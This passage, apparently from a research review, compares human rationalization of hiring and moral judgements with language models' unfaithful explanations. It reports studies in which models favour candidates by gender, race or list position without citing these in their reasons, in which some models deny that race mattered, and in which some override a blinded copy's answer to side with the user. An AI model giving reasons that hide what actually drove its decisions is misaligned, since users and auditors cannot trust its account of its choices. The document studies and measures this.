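Few people would hide that they care about kitchens, but Morris and colleagues caution that in choices about other people, participants may prefer not to know about their biases, or may know and not say. Their studies did not test this, but their method could be used to do so. Participants would choose between many pairs of job applicants whose race varied independently of their qualifications, then report how much race had mattered. Paying them for accuracy, as the researchers paid the observers, would help to distinguish participants who did not know about their biases from those who knew but did not report them.

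In one task in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models predicted from 1994 American census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Changing the person's race, sex or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely, whereas changing education or occupation did. But men did earn more than women in 1994, so a model that mentions this is only describing the labour market. There is much less reason for the explanation to leave sex out than when a model is choosing whom to hire.

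*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026) is a closer test that uses the same logic as the study of homes and films. The researchers had seven models repeatedly choose one of five invented family doctors and give a reason in a sentence or two. They varied patient ratings, fees, names and other details independently, so they could estimate how much each affected the choice from about 40,000 answers. Raising a doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased the chance of a recommendation by 31.4 percentage points. A female name added 2.5 points, and Black, Hispanic and South Asian names added 1.3 to 2.9 points over White ones. Gender or ethnicity appeared in at most 0.03 per cent of the stated reasons.

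A short explanation will naturally leave out small influences, so it matters how often gender should have been mentioned. With five doctors, each has a 20 per cent chance of being recommended on average. A gap of 2.5 points means roughly 21.25 per cent for women and 18.75 for men, so about 53 of every 100 recommendations went to women instead of 50. Gender therefore decided at least three choices in a hundred. A perfectly open model would have cited it at least that often, but the actual rate was no more than three in ten thousand.

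Being first on the list also helped a doctor, by about as much as an $11 cut in the fee, and the models' reasons did not reveal that either. Position on a list is not a sensitive subject, so embarrassment may not explain the omissions. The models may leave out whatever would make a poor reason, shameful or not, as the shoppers did with the position of the stockings. Six of the seven were small open models and the other was GPT-4o-mini, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models.

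A model's justification may deny that race mattered rather than leave it out. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) examined how much models trust information from different people, and found that some trusted Black sources more. Some of the models' justifications declared personal traits irrelevant, and one model wrote that it "does not adjust reliability based on the participant's race, gender, or profession". Such a denial may be false, but the automated search for unstated factors could still discard the bias because it counts denials as mentions.

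In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked models directly what they would have decided without being told a person's race and gender. To answer correctly, a model must account for how those facts affect its decisions. The researchers could check the answer by deleting the facts and asking again. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, each in eight versions for different combinations of race and gender. The table shows the average distance between these answers and those the same model gave when the facts were deleted. The unit is the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes", so a distance of 1.34 means the odds differed by a factor of almost four.

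| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a version with them removed, after seeing both | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction made the answers less like the truly blind ones, and asking the models to imagine not knowing had the worst effect. The differences between groups mostly shrank, though both models still favoured Black people under the first three instructions. A model can treat groups more equally and still be wrong about its blind decision, for instance by becoming more lenient with everyone, as Qwen did. Some of the error may therefore come from mentioning race and gender at all, and not from a lack of self-knowledge.

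People, too, are poor at estimating what they would have thought without a fact they know. Christian and Mazor cite hindsight research in which people fail at this even when they have an incentive to get it right. A model can avoid this problem by sending the case, with race and gender removed, to a fresh copy of itself and reading the answer. Both models mostly accepted the copy's decision, but Christian and Mazor found that in a minority of cases they overrode it and knowingly sided with the user. Ignorance of their own bias is not a good explanation for these overrides, because the models had already received the copy's decision.

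## Moral verdicts and the principles cited for them

A manager who says they hired an applicant for their schooling can point to the applicant's degree. People who call an act right or wrong more often cite a general principle, such as that nobody may kill an innocent person. If they choose the principle to fit a verdict they have already reached, it is no better evidence of why they reached that verdict than the degree is of why the manager hired the applicant. Psychologists disagree about how often people choose principles this way.

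### Haidt's social intuitionist model

In *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued that reasoning, which he defined as conscious thought that proceeds in steps, is rarely the direct cause of a moral judgement. In his social intuitionist model, a person hears about an act and a verdict simply appears in consciousness, along with a feeling of approval or disapproval. Reasoning usually starts when someone else asks for a justification. The person then defends the verdict as a lawyer defends a client, instead of weighing both sides.

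The model is social because reasons mostly affect other people. An argument can change a listener's mind, though Haidt thinks it does so by triggering a new intuition and seldom by logic alone. Friends' verdicts also influence people without any argument. Private thought can change a verdict too. People occasionally reason their way past a weak intuition, or they imagine themselves in someone else's place and feel differently about the act.

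Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, because much of his evidence came from outside moral judgement, including Nisbett and Wilson's work on how people explain their behaviour. He also showed why interviews about moral beliefs can't settle the question. In a 1991 study by Elliot Turiel and co-authors, people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and Turiel took the belief to explain the verdict. Haidt replied that the verdict could just as well explain the belief.

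### Condemnation without a reason

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, tested whether moral verdicts depend on reasons by rebutting the reasons that about 30 University of Virginia students gave in interviews. In the best-known story, an adult brother and sister have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. If a student objected that inbreeding is dangerous or that the siblings would suffer, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled this out.

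Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, report that the share of students who accepted the siblings' behaviour rose from 20 per cent at first to 32 per cent at the end, a difference of about four people in such a small sample. Many of the others ran out of arguments but still insisted that the act was wrong. This stubborn and puzzled attachment to a verdict without supporting reasons is called moral dumbfounding.

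Royzman and colleagues suspected that the students had a reason all along, namely that they did not believe the story. The researchers asked 24 other students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The claim that sex would not damage the siblings' relationship scored 25 on average, and the claim that it would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them scored 20.

They then repeated the interviews with 28 students, and 21 of them condemned the siblings. None of the 21 changed their minds, and 15 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong. By the original standard, these 15 were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, most students said they had felt pressured to drop the reason, or had thought they were supposed to assume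 that nobody came to harm. Some people in choice-swap experiments likewise kept quiet about a wrong photograph because they thought it was part of the experiment.

In a third study, 53 students answered three surveys over a semester. Only 14 both accepted that the act was harmless and thought it acceptable to break a moral norm when nobody gets hurt. Ten of these 14 did not condemn the siblings. When Royzman and colleagues interviewed the other four, one changed her verdict, one gave up the principle, and one said he had only meant that society disapproves. The fourth kept his verdict without a reason, which made him the only dumbfounded student of the 53.

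The ten students who had no reason to object and did not object are good evidence that reasons matter. The figure of 1 in 53 is less convincing, because the count excludes everyone who had a reason, whether or not that reason produced the verdict. Haidt's point about abortion applies here, since disgust at the act may have made students doubt that it was harmless. Royzman and colleagues accept that judging an act wrong may lead people to expect harm, but reply that people who sincerely expect harm do have reasons.

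*A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) provides stronger evidence that beliefs about harm affect the verdict. Stanley and colleagues suggested that people condemn the siblings for taking a risk, as they would condemn a drunk driver who got home safely. In a version of the story about first cousins, people who saw a greater risk of harm judged the act more harshly, with a correlation of about 0.6. Disgust correlated more strongly with the verdict, at 0.8. But people's verdicts became harsher when the researchers drew attention to harms that could have happened but had not, an effect that the correlations alone could not have shown.

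Researchers have continued to report dumbfounding despite this criticism. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier replication of the interviews and later work that still found dumbfounding under stricter rules for excluding people who had reasons. They estimate a false exclusion rate of 50 per cent for Royzman's rules and below 10 per cent for their own. They then tested three samples, one from China, one from India and one mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, and counted people as dumbfounded only if they chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". They found dumbfounded people in all three samples, though they accept that dumbfounding may be less common than early reports suggested. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill adds in his lecture notes, *Moral Dumbfounding*, that the original researchers predicted more dumbfounding over harmless offences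 than over harmful ones, a comparison that Royzman and colleagues did not make.

Even if dumbfounding is fairly common, most people asked about a moral verdict can find some reason for it, just as the invented manager can always find something in a file. Rebutting that reason shows whether they will keep the verdict without it, but not what caused the verdict.

### Chip Ellsworth and Tyrone Payton

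To find the cause, researchers can change a detail that people consider irrelevant and see whether people's verdicts and principles change. Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, did this by varying names. They first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should count in deciding whether to harm someone for a greater good. Of these, 87 per cent said race should not count, and 92 per cent said the same of the victim's birthday. Liberals and conservatives did not reliably differ.

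In the first experiment, 88 students read about someone who throws a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. For half of them, the man was Tyrone Payton and the 100 people were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the other half, he was Chip Ellsworth III and the 100 were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students rated how justified and how moral the act was. They also rated how much they agreed with general statements, for example that saving many innocent people sometimes requires letting one die, or that we should never violate core principles such as the ban on killing innocent people.

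The first statement expresses consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. The second expresses deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they lead to a better result. Uhlmann and colleagues combined all the ratings into one score for consequentialism. Liberal students scored higher when Chip died than when Tyrone did, a difference that would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tries. More conservative students showed no such difference, but the sample leaned left, so many of them were probably closer to the centre than to the right.

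In the orchestra scenario, the race of the people saved changed along with the victim's, which complicates this result. A second experiment, with 176 students and other adults, changed only the victim's name. In its scenario, a crowded lifeboat will sink unless someone throws a badly injured man overboard, and he will die in any case. Liberals again endorsed consequentialism more readily when Chip was the victim, though the evidence was weaker. Uhlmann and colleagues asked the adults recruited in a public place whether they would have answered differently if the man had been of another race, and 92 per cent said no.

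Uhlmann and colleagues think that liberals' strong aversion to anti-Black prejudice made Tyrone's death harder for them to accept. That is plausible, but "Chip Ellsworth III" also sounds rich, so some liberals may have reacted to class. Names on résumés have the same ambiguity. Of the participants asked to guess the man's race, 79 per cent took Chip to be White and 64 per cent took Tyrone to be Black, as intended.

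### Reading both versions

The liberals might have believed, on reflection, that a Black man's life should count for more, for example because of past injustice, in which case they were applying their principles consistently. To test this, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 38 students both trolley stories, one after the other. The table shows average scores for consequentialism, where 0 is the average for the whole sample.

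| Students | Story read first | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Tyrone dies | −0.45 | −0.51 |
| Liberal | Chip dies | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Conservative | Tyrone dies | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Conservative | Chip dies | −0.18 | −0.10 |

Most students treated the two victims alike. First and second scores correlated at 0.98, and 24 of the 38 students gave identical ratings. Liberals who rejected sacrificing Tyrone later rejected sacrificing Chip too. In written answers, every student said that race should not affect such a decision.

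This counts strongly against the idea that liberals openly valued the victims differently. It also suggests that the principle affected students' judgments and wasn't only cited to justify them, because endorsing it seems to have constrained their next verdict. However, they may simply have wanted to look consistent, which was easy because the stories were so similar.

The experiment is much weaker as a replication of the bias. The published test appears to treat each student's two nearly identical answers as independent. Counting each student once would roughly halve the test statistic, and chance could then explain the result. The conservatives' first scores also differ by about as much as the liberals', but in the opposite direction. With so few students, it is hard to say that only liberals responded to the names.

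Two further experiments used scenarios about the Iraq war. Among 144 students, conservatives were more willing to accept civilian deaths for a greater good when American troops killed Iraqis than when Iraqi insurgents killed Americans. Liberals showed no reliable difference. The versions also differed in who attacked and for what cause, so a conservative who believed the American cause was just could have applied the same principle to both and still answered differently.

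In the last experiment, 92 students unscrambled sentences containing either patriotic words or words such as "diversity" before reading the same stories. Those who had seen patriotic words were more accepting of Iraqi deaths, averaging 4.17 on the seven-point scale against 3.59. Only this experiment tried to change people's leanings instead of relying on their existing ones. However, experiments that try to influence people with incidental words have often failed to replicate, and this result was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

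Another weakness of all the experiments is that the score combines the verdict on the particular act with agreement with general principles, and Uhlmann and colleagues did not report the two separately. The ratings were closely related, so the name probably affected both, but it may have affected the verdicts more.

### The closest human parallel

These experiments resemble tests of language models more closely than most of the work on hiring does. In the lifeboat story, only a name changed. The principles participants endorsed did not mention race, and nearly all of those asked denied that race had affected them. The bias also favoured the Black man, just as many of the models tested on hiring favour Black candidates.

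Inconsistency is easier to detect in how people apply moral principles than in how they apply hiring criteria. A manager who favors education in one decision and experience in another may be filling two different jobs. But a rule against killing innocent people covers Chip and Tyrone equally, so someone who applies it only to Tyrone is making an exception that the rule does not include.

In the experiment with both stories, participants who saw only one version showed a bias that disappeared when the same person saw both. Anyone auditing a model should therefore put each version in a separate conversation, because a model that judges both in one conversation has its first verdict available and can repeat it. Several models ranked identical job applications equally when they were given them side by side.

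### How models justify moral choices

Language models rarely seem to lack a principle to cite for their moral verdicts. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of a man deciding whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. They collected more than 600 responses and had other language models sort the reasons into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development.

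| Stage and typical reasons | Models | Typical human figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: punishment and self-interest | 1% | about 15% |
| 3: other people's expectations | 3% | about 15% |
| 4: law and social rules | 10% | about 50% |
| 5: rights and social contracts | 55% | about 15% |
| 6: universal principles | 31% | about 5% |

Some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage better, which Kasat and colleagues call moral decoupling. For example, a model might appeal to universal human dignity and then pick the option that merely obeys the law. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained for reasoning. But decoupling was the exception, since reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated across all the models.

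Choices also probably don't have stages, since Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at the same stage can disagree about whether the husband should steal the drug. A mismatch between a high-stage reason and a "low-stage" choice may therefore reflect how the researchers classified the choice. The judges were also models trained to give acceptable answers, and Kasat and colleagues admit that such training favors language similar to that of Kohlberg's highest stages.

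They also found that a model's reasons stayed at nearly the same stage from one dilemma to the next, and concluded that the model was not responding to the particular problem. That conclusion goes too far, because two responses can both appeal to rights and recommend opposite actions, and a person with settled principles would produce the same pattern.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) identified directions in models' activations for concepts such as care, fairness and loyalty, and shifted the models' moral judgements by moving activations along them. So the moral concepts these models talk about do affect their judgements, but this does not show that a model decided a case by the principle it cites. Yu and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Simmons in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person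 asking.

Small changes to a dilemma can shift a model's choice. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) varied 302 dilemmas in which a character can break a moral rule, for instance by killing a gang leader to save hostages. One variation spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and another replaced strangers with people close to the character, such as family. They put each version to 22 models 60 times, varying the wording of the question and the order of the options. Most variations made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

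A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts similar in size to the models'. People responded most to personal relationships (12 points), then to suffering (11) and least to consequences (8), whereas the models on average responded most to consequences. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its verdicts where people changed theirs.

These shifts are not evidence of hidden bias, because most people would openly say that they broke a rule to save their own family, and many would defend it. The main results also concern choices, not the reasons given for them. However, Sauter and Schirmer cite a 2025 study by Sorin and co-authors in which models' moral judgements changed with socio-demographic details.

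A full counterpart to the lifeboat experiment would both vary the dilemma and analyse the reasons given. Kasat and colleagues recorded reasons but did not vary a name. Sauter and Schirmer did vary the dilemmas, but they did not analyse reasons. A test in which GPT-5.2 chose between the deaths of four men and four women comes closer, because researchers had its explanation and also swapped the genders, but one dilemma is too little to show a bias in either direction.

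### When a change of principle is not rationalization

Suppose a model approves of throwing the injured man overboard in 60 per cent of its runs, whether he is named Chip or Tyrone. When it approves, it writes that saving the most lives comes first, and when it disapproves, it writes that nobody may kill an innocent person. An auditor who runs each version once will get different verdicts, and therefore different principles, in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 per cent of pairs, even though the name has no effect.

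People can also be torn between two sound principles. Someone who agrees that an innocent death is "sometimes" necessary has not said when, so they can accept it in one case and reject it in another without contradicting themselves. In the lifeboat experiment, each person judged only one man, so the inconsistency was between groups and no individual contradicted themselves.

Letting a verdict change a principle isn't always a mistake, either. Philosophers regularly test a principle against an imagined case and revise it if the result seems plainly wrong. A student who felt that sacrificing Tyrone was wrong, and trusted consequentialism less as a result, did something similar. But the feeling depended partly on a name that the student considered irrelevant. That fits Schwitzgebel and Ellis's account of rationalization, in which a poor reason biases both the conclusion and the search for arguments.

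Cushman argued in 2020 that even genuine rationalization can be useful. Habits, instincts and social norms guide much of what people do, and they often contain information that a person has never put into words. Someone raised never to eat a certain berry may decide, when asked, that it must be poisonous. This explanation of the habit is false, because the belief came afterward. But the berry may well be poisonous, and the person can now use that belief to reason about new situations, such as whether to let a dog eat the berries.

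The benefit depends on whether the new belief keeps what was valuable in the old influence. If liberals hesitated over Tyrone out of concern about racial injustice, the principle they endorsed left that concern out. When they then read about Chip, they applied a general ban on sacrifice to a case where the concern did not arise. A manager who turns a preference for men into a belief about schooling also applies the wrong lesson to the next decision.

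To show rationalization, researchers need evidence that the verdict does not depend on the principle. They could rebut the principle, as the dumbfounding interviewers did, although Royzman's study shows that people may say they have given up a reason and still believe it. They could also ask for the principle before revealing the name, as in the hiring experiment where volunteers committed to criteria in advance.

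None of this would show whether people are aware of the bias. Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people often recognise their own biased reasoning when they have moral grounds for it, and feel justified in believing something morally desirable even when they think the evidence is lacking. The liberals in the lifeboat experiment may have been less aware of their bias, or less willing to admit it, because they thought race should not count at all.

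## Whether models learned the pattern from people

A model's bias towards one group and its habit of giving neutral reasons for its choices may have different origins. A trainee could learn from the invented manager to justify every hire by the candidate's best qualification, then give the same kind of reason when favouring women. Likewise, a model could learn to explain choices the way people do without adopting their preferences.

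### Three possible routes

The simplest possibility is that models copied the pattern from human writing. A base model's training text includes many rejections, references and court rulings that explain a choice in acceptable terms. A model that learned both the choices and the explanations would show people's biases along with their neutral reasons before any post-training.

Post-training, in which developers train assistants on sample answers and people's ratings of answers, could also produce the pattern. The samples may encourage favourable treatment of disadvantaged groups, and raters are likely to mark down an answer that cites an applicant's race. Because raters judge only the text, training can remove mentions of race without removing race's influence on the decision.

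Alternatively, models may show this pattern without having learned it from people. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had computed a sum, it described a method it hadn't used. A similar mismatch could lead any model to leave out some of the factors behind a decision.

| Route | Base models | Direction of the bias | Factors with no social meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying people | Biased, with neutral reasons | The same as in people | Left out where people leave them out |
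| Reward in post-training | Less biased, or more candid, than the finished assistant | Whatever the training favours | Mentioned, since raters have no reason to object |
| Gap between computing and describing | Inaccurate reasons from the start | None in particular | Left out, like race and gender |

The routes can combine. The last column is also harder to use than it looks, because people also leave out some factors that have no social meaning. The shoppers never said they chose stockings because of their position, so a model that leaves list order out of its reasons could be copying people.

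### The same hiring test before and after post-training

The best evidence on base models comes from Wang and colleagues, who gave the same hiring test to ten post-trained models and their base versions. For each of 177 American occupations, they generated 100 candidates from labour statistics, with known amounts of education, experience and skill. They made eight versions of each résumé, one for each combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not, and stated these traits explicitly in a block near the top. Each model then made 70,800 choices, each between two different candidates.

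The candidates differed in qualifications as well as group, so Wang and colleagues estimated how much each feature shifted the odds:

log(odds of choosing *i* over *j*) = β × (difference in group) + δ × (difference in qualifications) + λ × (difference in position).

Across the 20 post-trained models tested, β for women was 0.119, which multiplies the odds by 1.13. A model with this coefficient would pick a woman over an otherwise identical man about 53 times in 100. Every post-trained model favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates. Disabled candidates did worse on average, though some models favoured them.

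The next table shows the weights in the ten matched pairs.

| Feature | Base | Post-trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not man | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black, not White | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| Disabled, not non-disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| Grades, one standard deviation higher | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |
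| General skills, one standard deviation higher | 0.074 | 0.304 | 4.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that post-training causes most of the demographic effects. But post-training increased the effect of qualifications almost as much as it increased the demographic effects. The base models had hardly used the résumés, and a statistical model that included both demographics and qualifications predicted their choices no better than chance. The base models' small demographic gaps are therefore weak evidence that they were fair.

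The preferences changed much less when measured against education. Being a woman was worth about 1.2 extra years of education in the base models and 1.3 after post-training. The advantage for being Black rose from 0.9 years to 1.0, and the disability penalty shrank from 1.6 years to 0.9. On this reading, post-training mainly made the models more decisive, which strengthened the effect of preferences they already had. Disabled applicants still face a larger penalty after post-training, even though it shrank relative to education.

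But greater decisiveness can't fully explain the results for gender. In the occupations with the smallest share of women, the base models had almost no preference for women. In those with the largest share, being a woman raised the odds by about 5 per cent. If post-training had only made the models more decisive, this difference between occupations should have grown about fourfold, but it did not grow detectably. Instead, the odds for women rose by 10 to 12 per cent across the whole range. The base models seem to have copied their pattern from people, since it follows who actually does these jobs, but post-training seems to have added the nearly uniform rise.

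### A higher return on the same skills

The post-trained models also gave skills more weight when a member of a disadvantaged group had them. A one-standard-deviation increase in general skills added 0.19 to the log odds for a White man without a disability and 0.32 for a woman who was otherwise the same. In Boston and Chicago, by contrast, better credentials seemed to help Black applicants less than White applicants.

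This is better evidence of shifting criteria than two explanations that treat the same debt ratio differently, because it covers every choice rather than selected ones. But the models gave disabled candidates the largest bonus for skills while penalising them overall. This result does not match the manager who shifts his criteria to suit a preference and always finds a reason to hire the man.

Résumés that listed no work experience also left out the candidate's general skills, which appeared only in the job descriptions. With these résumés, women's advantage was smaller and the disability penalty was larger. Wang and colleagues compare this to employers who assume the worst about a group when they lack information about the person.

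### The direction of the bias

Wang and colleagues used a meta-analysis of 169 experiments from several countries to compare the models with employers. The percentages show how much more or less often the first group succeeded.

| Comparison | Employers | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White | −32% | +2% | +9% |
| Women and men | +4% | +3% | +13% |
| Disabled and non-disabled | −41% | −3% | −6% |

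The directions of the human and model biases are more informative than their sizes, which are not strictly comparable because an employer can call back both applicants while a model had to pick one. If base models simply copied employers, they would penalise Black candidates, but the models slightly favoured these candidates. They leaned the same way as employers on gender and disability. The test may also have been unlike anything in the training text, since few real résumés contain a block stating the applicant's race.

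Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the disability penalty in the training data of Olmo-3, the only model family they tested whose data are fully open. Of about 110,000 examples meant to teach safe behaviour, 4.6 per cent mentioned disability, 5.1 per cent race and 5.8 per cent gender. The difference was larger among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34 per cent less often than gender and 40 per cent less often than race.

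That fits the idea that models learn to favour the groups defended in their training. But the evidence covers only three groups in one model family, and the order doesn't fully match. Race appeared slightly more often than gender in the examples about equality, but the average advantage was larger for women than for Black candidates. Wang and colleagues did not test the idea directly by retraining a model with more examples about disability.

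They also examined the activations of Olmo-3-32B, using 1,770 pairs of candidates, all described as White men without disabilities. They changed one label on the first candidate in each pair and measured, at each layer, how far the change moved the activations towards choosing that candidate. They then subtracted the figure for the base model. Post-training made little difference in the early layers, but by the final layer it had shifted the effect by +0.44 for race, +0.27 for gender and −0.08 for disability. The final layer feeds directly into the answer, so these figures add little information beyond the model's choices. Averaged over all layers, the shift was positive for all three attributes and smallest for disability.

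### Overcorrection and exclusion in small open models

The direction of the bias can also depend on the employer's wording. In an experiment on race, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* used 20 pairs of job advertisements. In each pair, one advertisement promised equal opportunity and welcomed under-represented groups, while the other asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style, wording based on research into how elite firms exclude people. Six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters rated how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate on a scale from 1 to 10, given only the candidate's race and the fact that the person was looking for work.

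| Candidate | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |

With inclusive wording, most models favoured the non-White candidates, by up to 2.03 points in Gemma 3. The study calls this "prosocial overcorrection". With the other wording, the average advantage mostly disappeared but did not reverse, except in Mistral, which scored non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones.

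Mistral's result resembles the human finding that prejudice has more effect when an employer supplies a justification, such as the need to "fit in". But the models were recommending jobs to candidates, so a low score could instead mean that a Black candidate would not enjoy working there. When the same six models played job seekers, the "cultural fit" wording lowered Black personas' interest by 1.60 points and White personas' interest by 0.68. Similarly, an advertisement that welcomes under-represented groups may be a better match for a member of one.

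Gemma and Mistral showed opposite results, so it is unlikely that models simply reproduce one bias from the human text they all learn from. We would expect opposite results if each developer's training pushed in a different direction, but the study included no base models to check this.

### Prejudice against a dialect

In the hiring tests, post-training seems to have changed the models' decisions, but an influential earlier experiment suggested that post-training mostly hid models' prejudice. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, without mentioning race. They gave the models tweets in African American English and in standard English, many of them pairs with the same meaning, and compared the probabilities the models gave to adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent"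 as descriptions of the writer.

The models' associations with African American English were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans that researchers had recorded in people, and they most closely matched a survey from 1933. When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models directly about African Americans, the answers were much more positive and most closely matched a survey from 2012. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models also convicted more speakers of African American English (68.7 per cent) than of standard English (62.1 per cent).

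Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of post-training by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had further training on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the open stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of the hidden stereotypes was about −1.1 in GPT-3 and −1.0 in GPT-3.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

They attribute the hidden prejudice to web text, which includes parodies of the dialect. Developers filter out open racism and train against it, but their feedback data had no examples that taught equal treatment of dialects. On this account, models copy prejudice from the text, and post-training removes only the open part. A model could therefore seem to share the double standard of people who report positive attitudes and still discriminate, without having learned that double standard from them.

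Newer models still show a bias against African American English. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model rate paired tweets on twelve traits. All three rated the African American English versions as less articulate and less sophisticated, and the gap usually grew when a model was shown both versions together. Naming the dialects often widened the gap further, which seems to contradict the idea that post-training suppresses open bias. But calling one version "standard" could itself lead a model to rate the other as less polished, and naming a dialect is not the same as asking about African Americans.

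Part of the measured effect may have nothing to do with race. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested how dialect affected the adjectives that ten open models associated with tenants, neighbours and roommates. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin both raised the probability of negative adjectives. As a control, they replaced the dialect difference with a trivial one, such as liking red versus liking blue. The dialect effects were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as the control effects. Nigerian Pidgin also made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for a roommate, which is inconsistent with a coherent stereotype.

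Abdullah and Orji argue that it still matters which adjectives rose, since "shady" rose most for a neighbour who used African American English and "foreign" rose most for Nigerian Pidgin. Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects and text with random errors, and neither explained their result. Still, the control shows that a model's probabilities can shift for reasons that no person would recognise as prejudice.

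### Whether post-training hides race from the model

Post-training may reduce racial bias more when a model recognises that a question concerns race. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 70B with its base version. After post-training, agreement with statements linking "black" to bad things fell from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. But when the model had to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", the share of cases in which it gave "black" the bad word rose from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent.

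Sun and colleagues found that the post-trained model represented "black" and "white" in the matching task mainly as colours. They suggest that it therefore did not process the task as a racial question, so its safety training did not take effect. In a smaller Llama model, replacing the two words' internal representations with those from a prompt about race reduced the bias from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent.

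But if the model treats the words as colours, its answers may not be about people. The figure was 93.6 per cent when the prompt said the words were colours, almost the same as when it didn't. With first names such as DeShawn and Jake, the figure fell to 38.5 per cent, where 50 would mean no preference. The clearest test of racial bias therefore showed a lean against White names, as the hiring tests did.

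Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction in three models' activations that separates experts from novices. Moving activations along it changed how often the models recommended hiring someone. Users' stated race or gender sometimes shifted where a model placed them along this direction, even when its written answers stayed equally complex. The shifts did not always match human prejudices. Gemma-2-9B, for example, represented Black, Hispanic and low-income users as relatively expert.

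### Where the neutral reasons come from

None of these experiments collected reasons for a hiring decision from both a base model and its post-trained version, so the origin of the neutral reasons is less certain than the origin of the bias. One clue is that the reasons stayed neutral when the bias changed direction. The models in Turpin's 2023 tests leaned towards stereotypes, while those that Karvonen and Marks tested in 2025 favoured Black and female applicants, but neither set gave race as a reason. Laboratory participants who favoured Black applicants mostly didn't either. Because neutral reasons accompanied bias in both directions, giving them can't depend on hostility to a particular group.

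Models also leave out influences that nobody would be ashamed of. James Chua and Owain Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that an ordinary DeepSeek model seldom mentioned that a professor's supposed opinion had swayed it. Turpin's models did not mention that the correct option in every example was A, and formal writing swayed loan decisions without appearing in the stated reasons. These omissions are hard to explain as tact about race, but we would expect them if there is a gap between how models compute their answers and how they describe doing so.

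Some of the gap may arise because models give their reasons after they have largely settled on an answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) could usually predict a post-trained model's final answer from its activations just before it began to reason. Shifting those activations often reversed the answer, so they helped cause it. A model that has nearly settled on rejecting an applicant may then write whatever reasons support a rejection, as Haidt thought people do with moral verdicts.

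The gap seems to exist before post-training. *RFEval* (2026) inserts altered reasoning into a model's text and checks whether the rest of the reasoning and the answer are consistent with it. Two base models passed in only 59 and 66 per cent of the cases that counted. Training that rewards correct answers could make this worse, perhaps because it rewards them even when the reasoning doesn't support them. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separated the effects of pretraining, later training data and chance on the errors of judgement that models share with people. Pretraining was the main cause, which supports an early origin for biases, but the study did not examine the reasons models gave.

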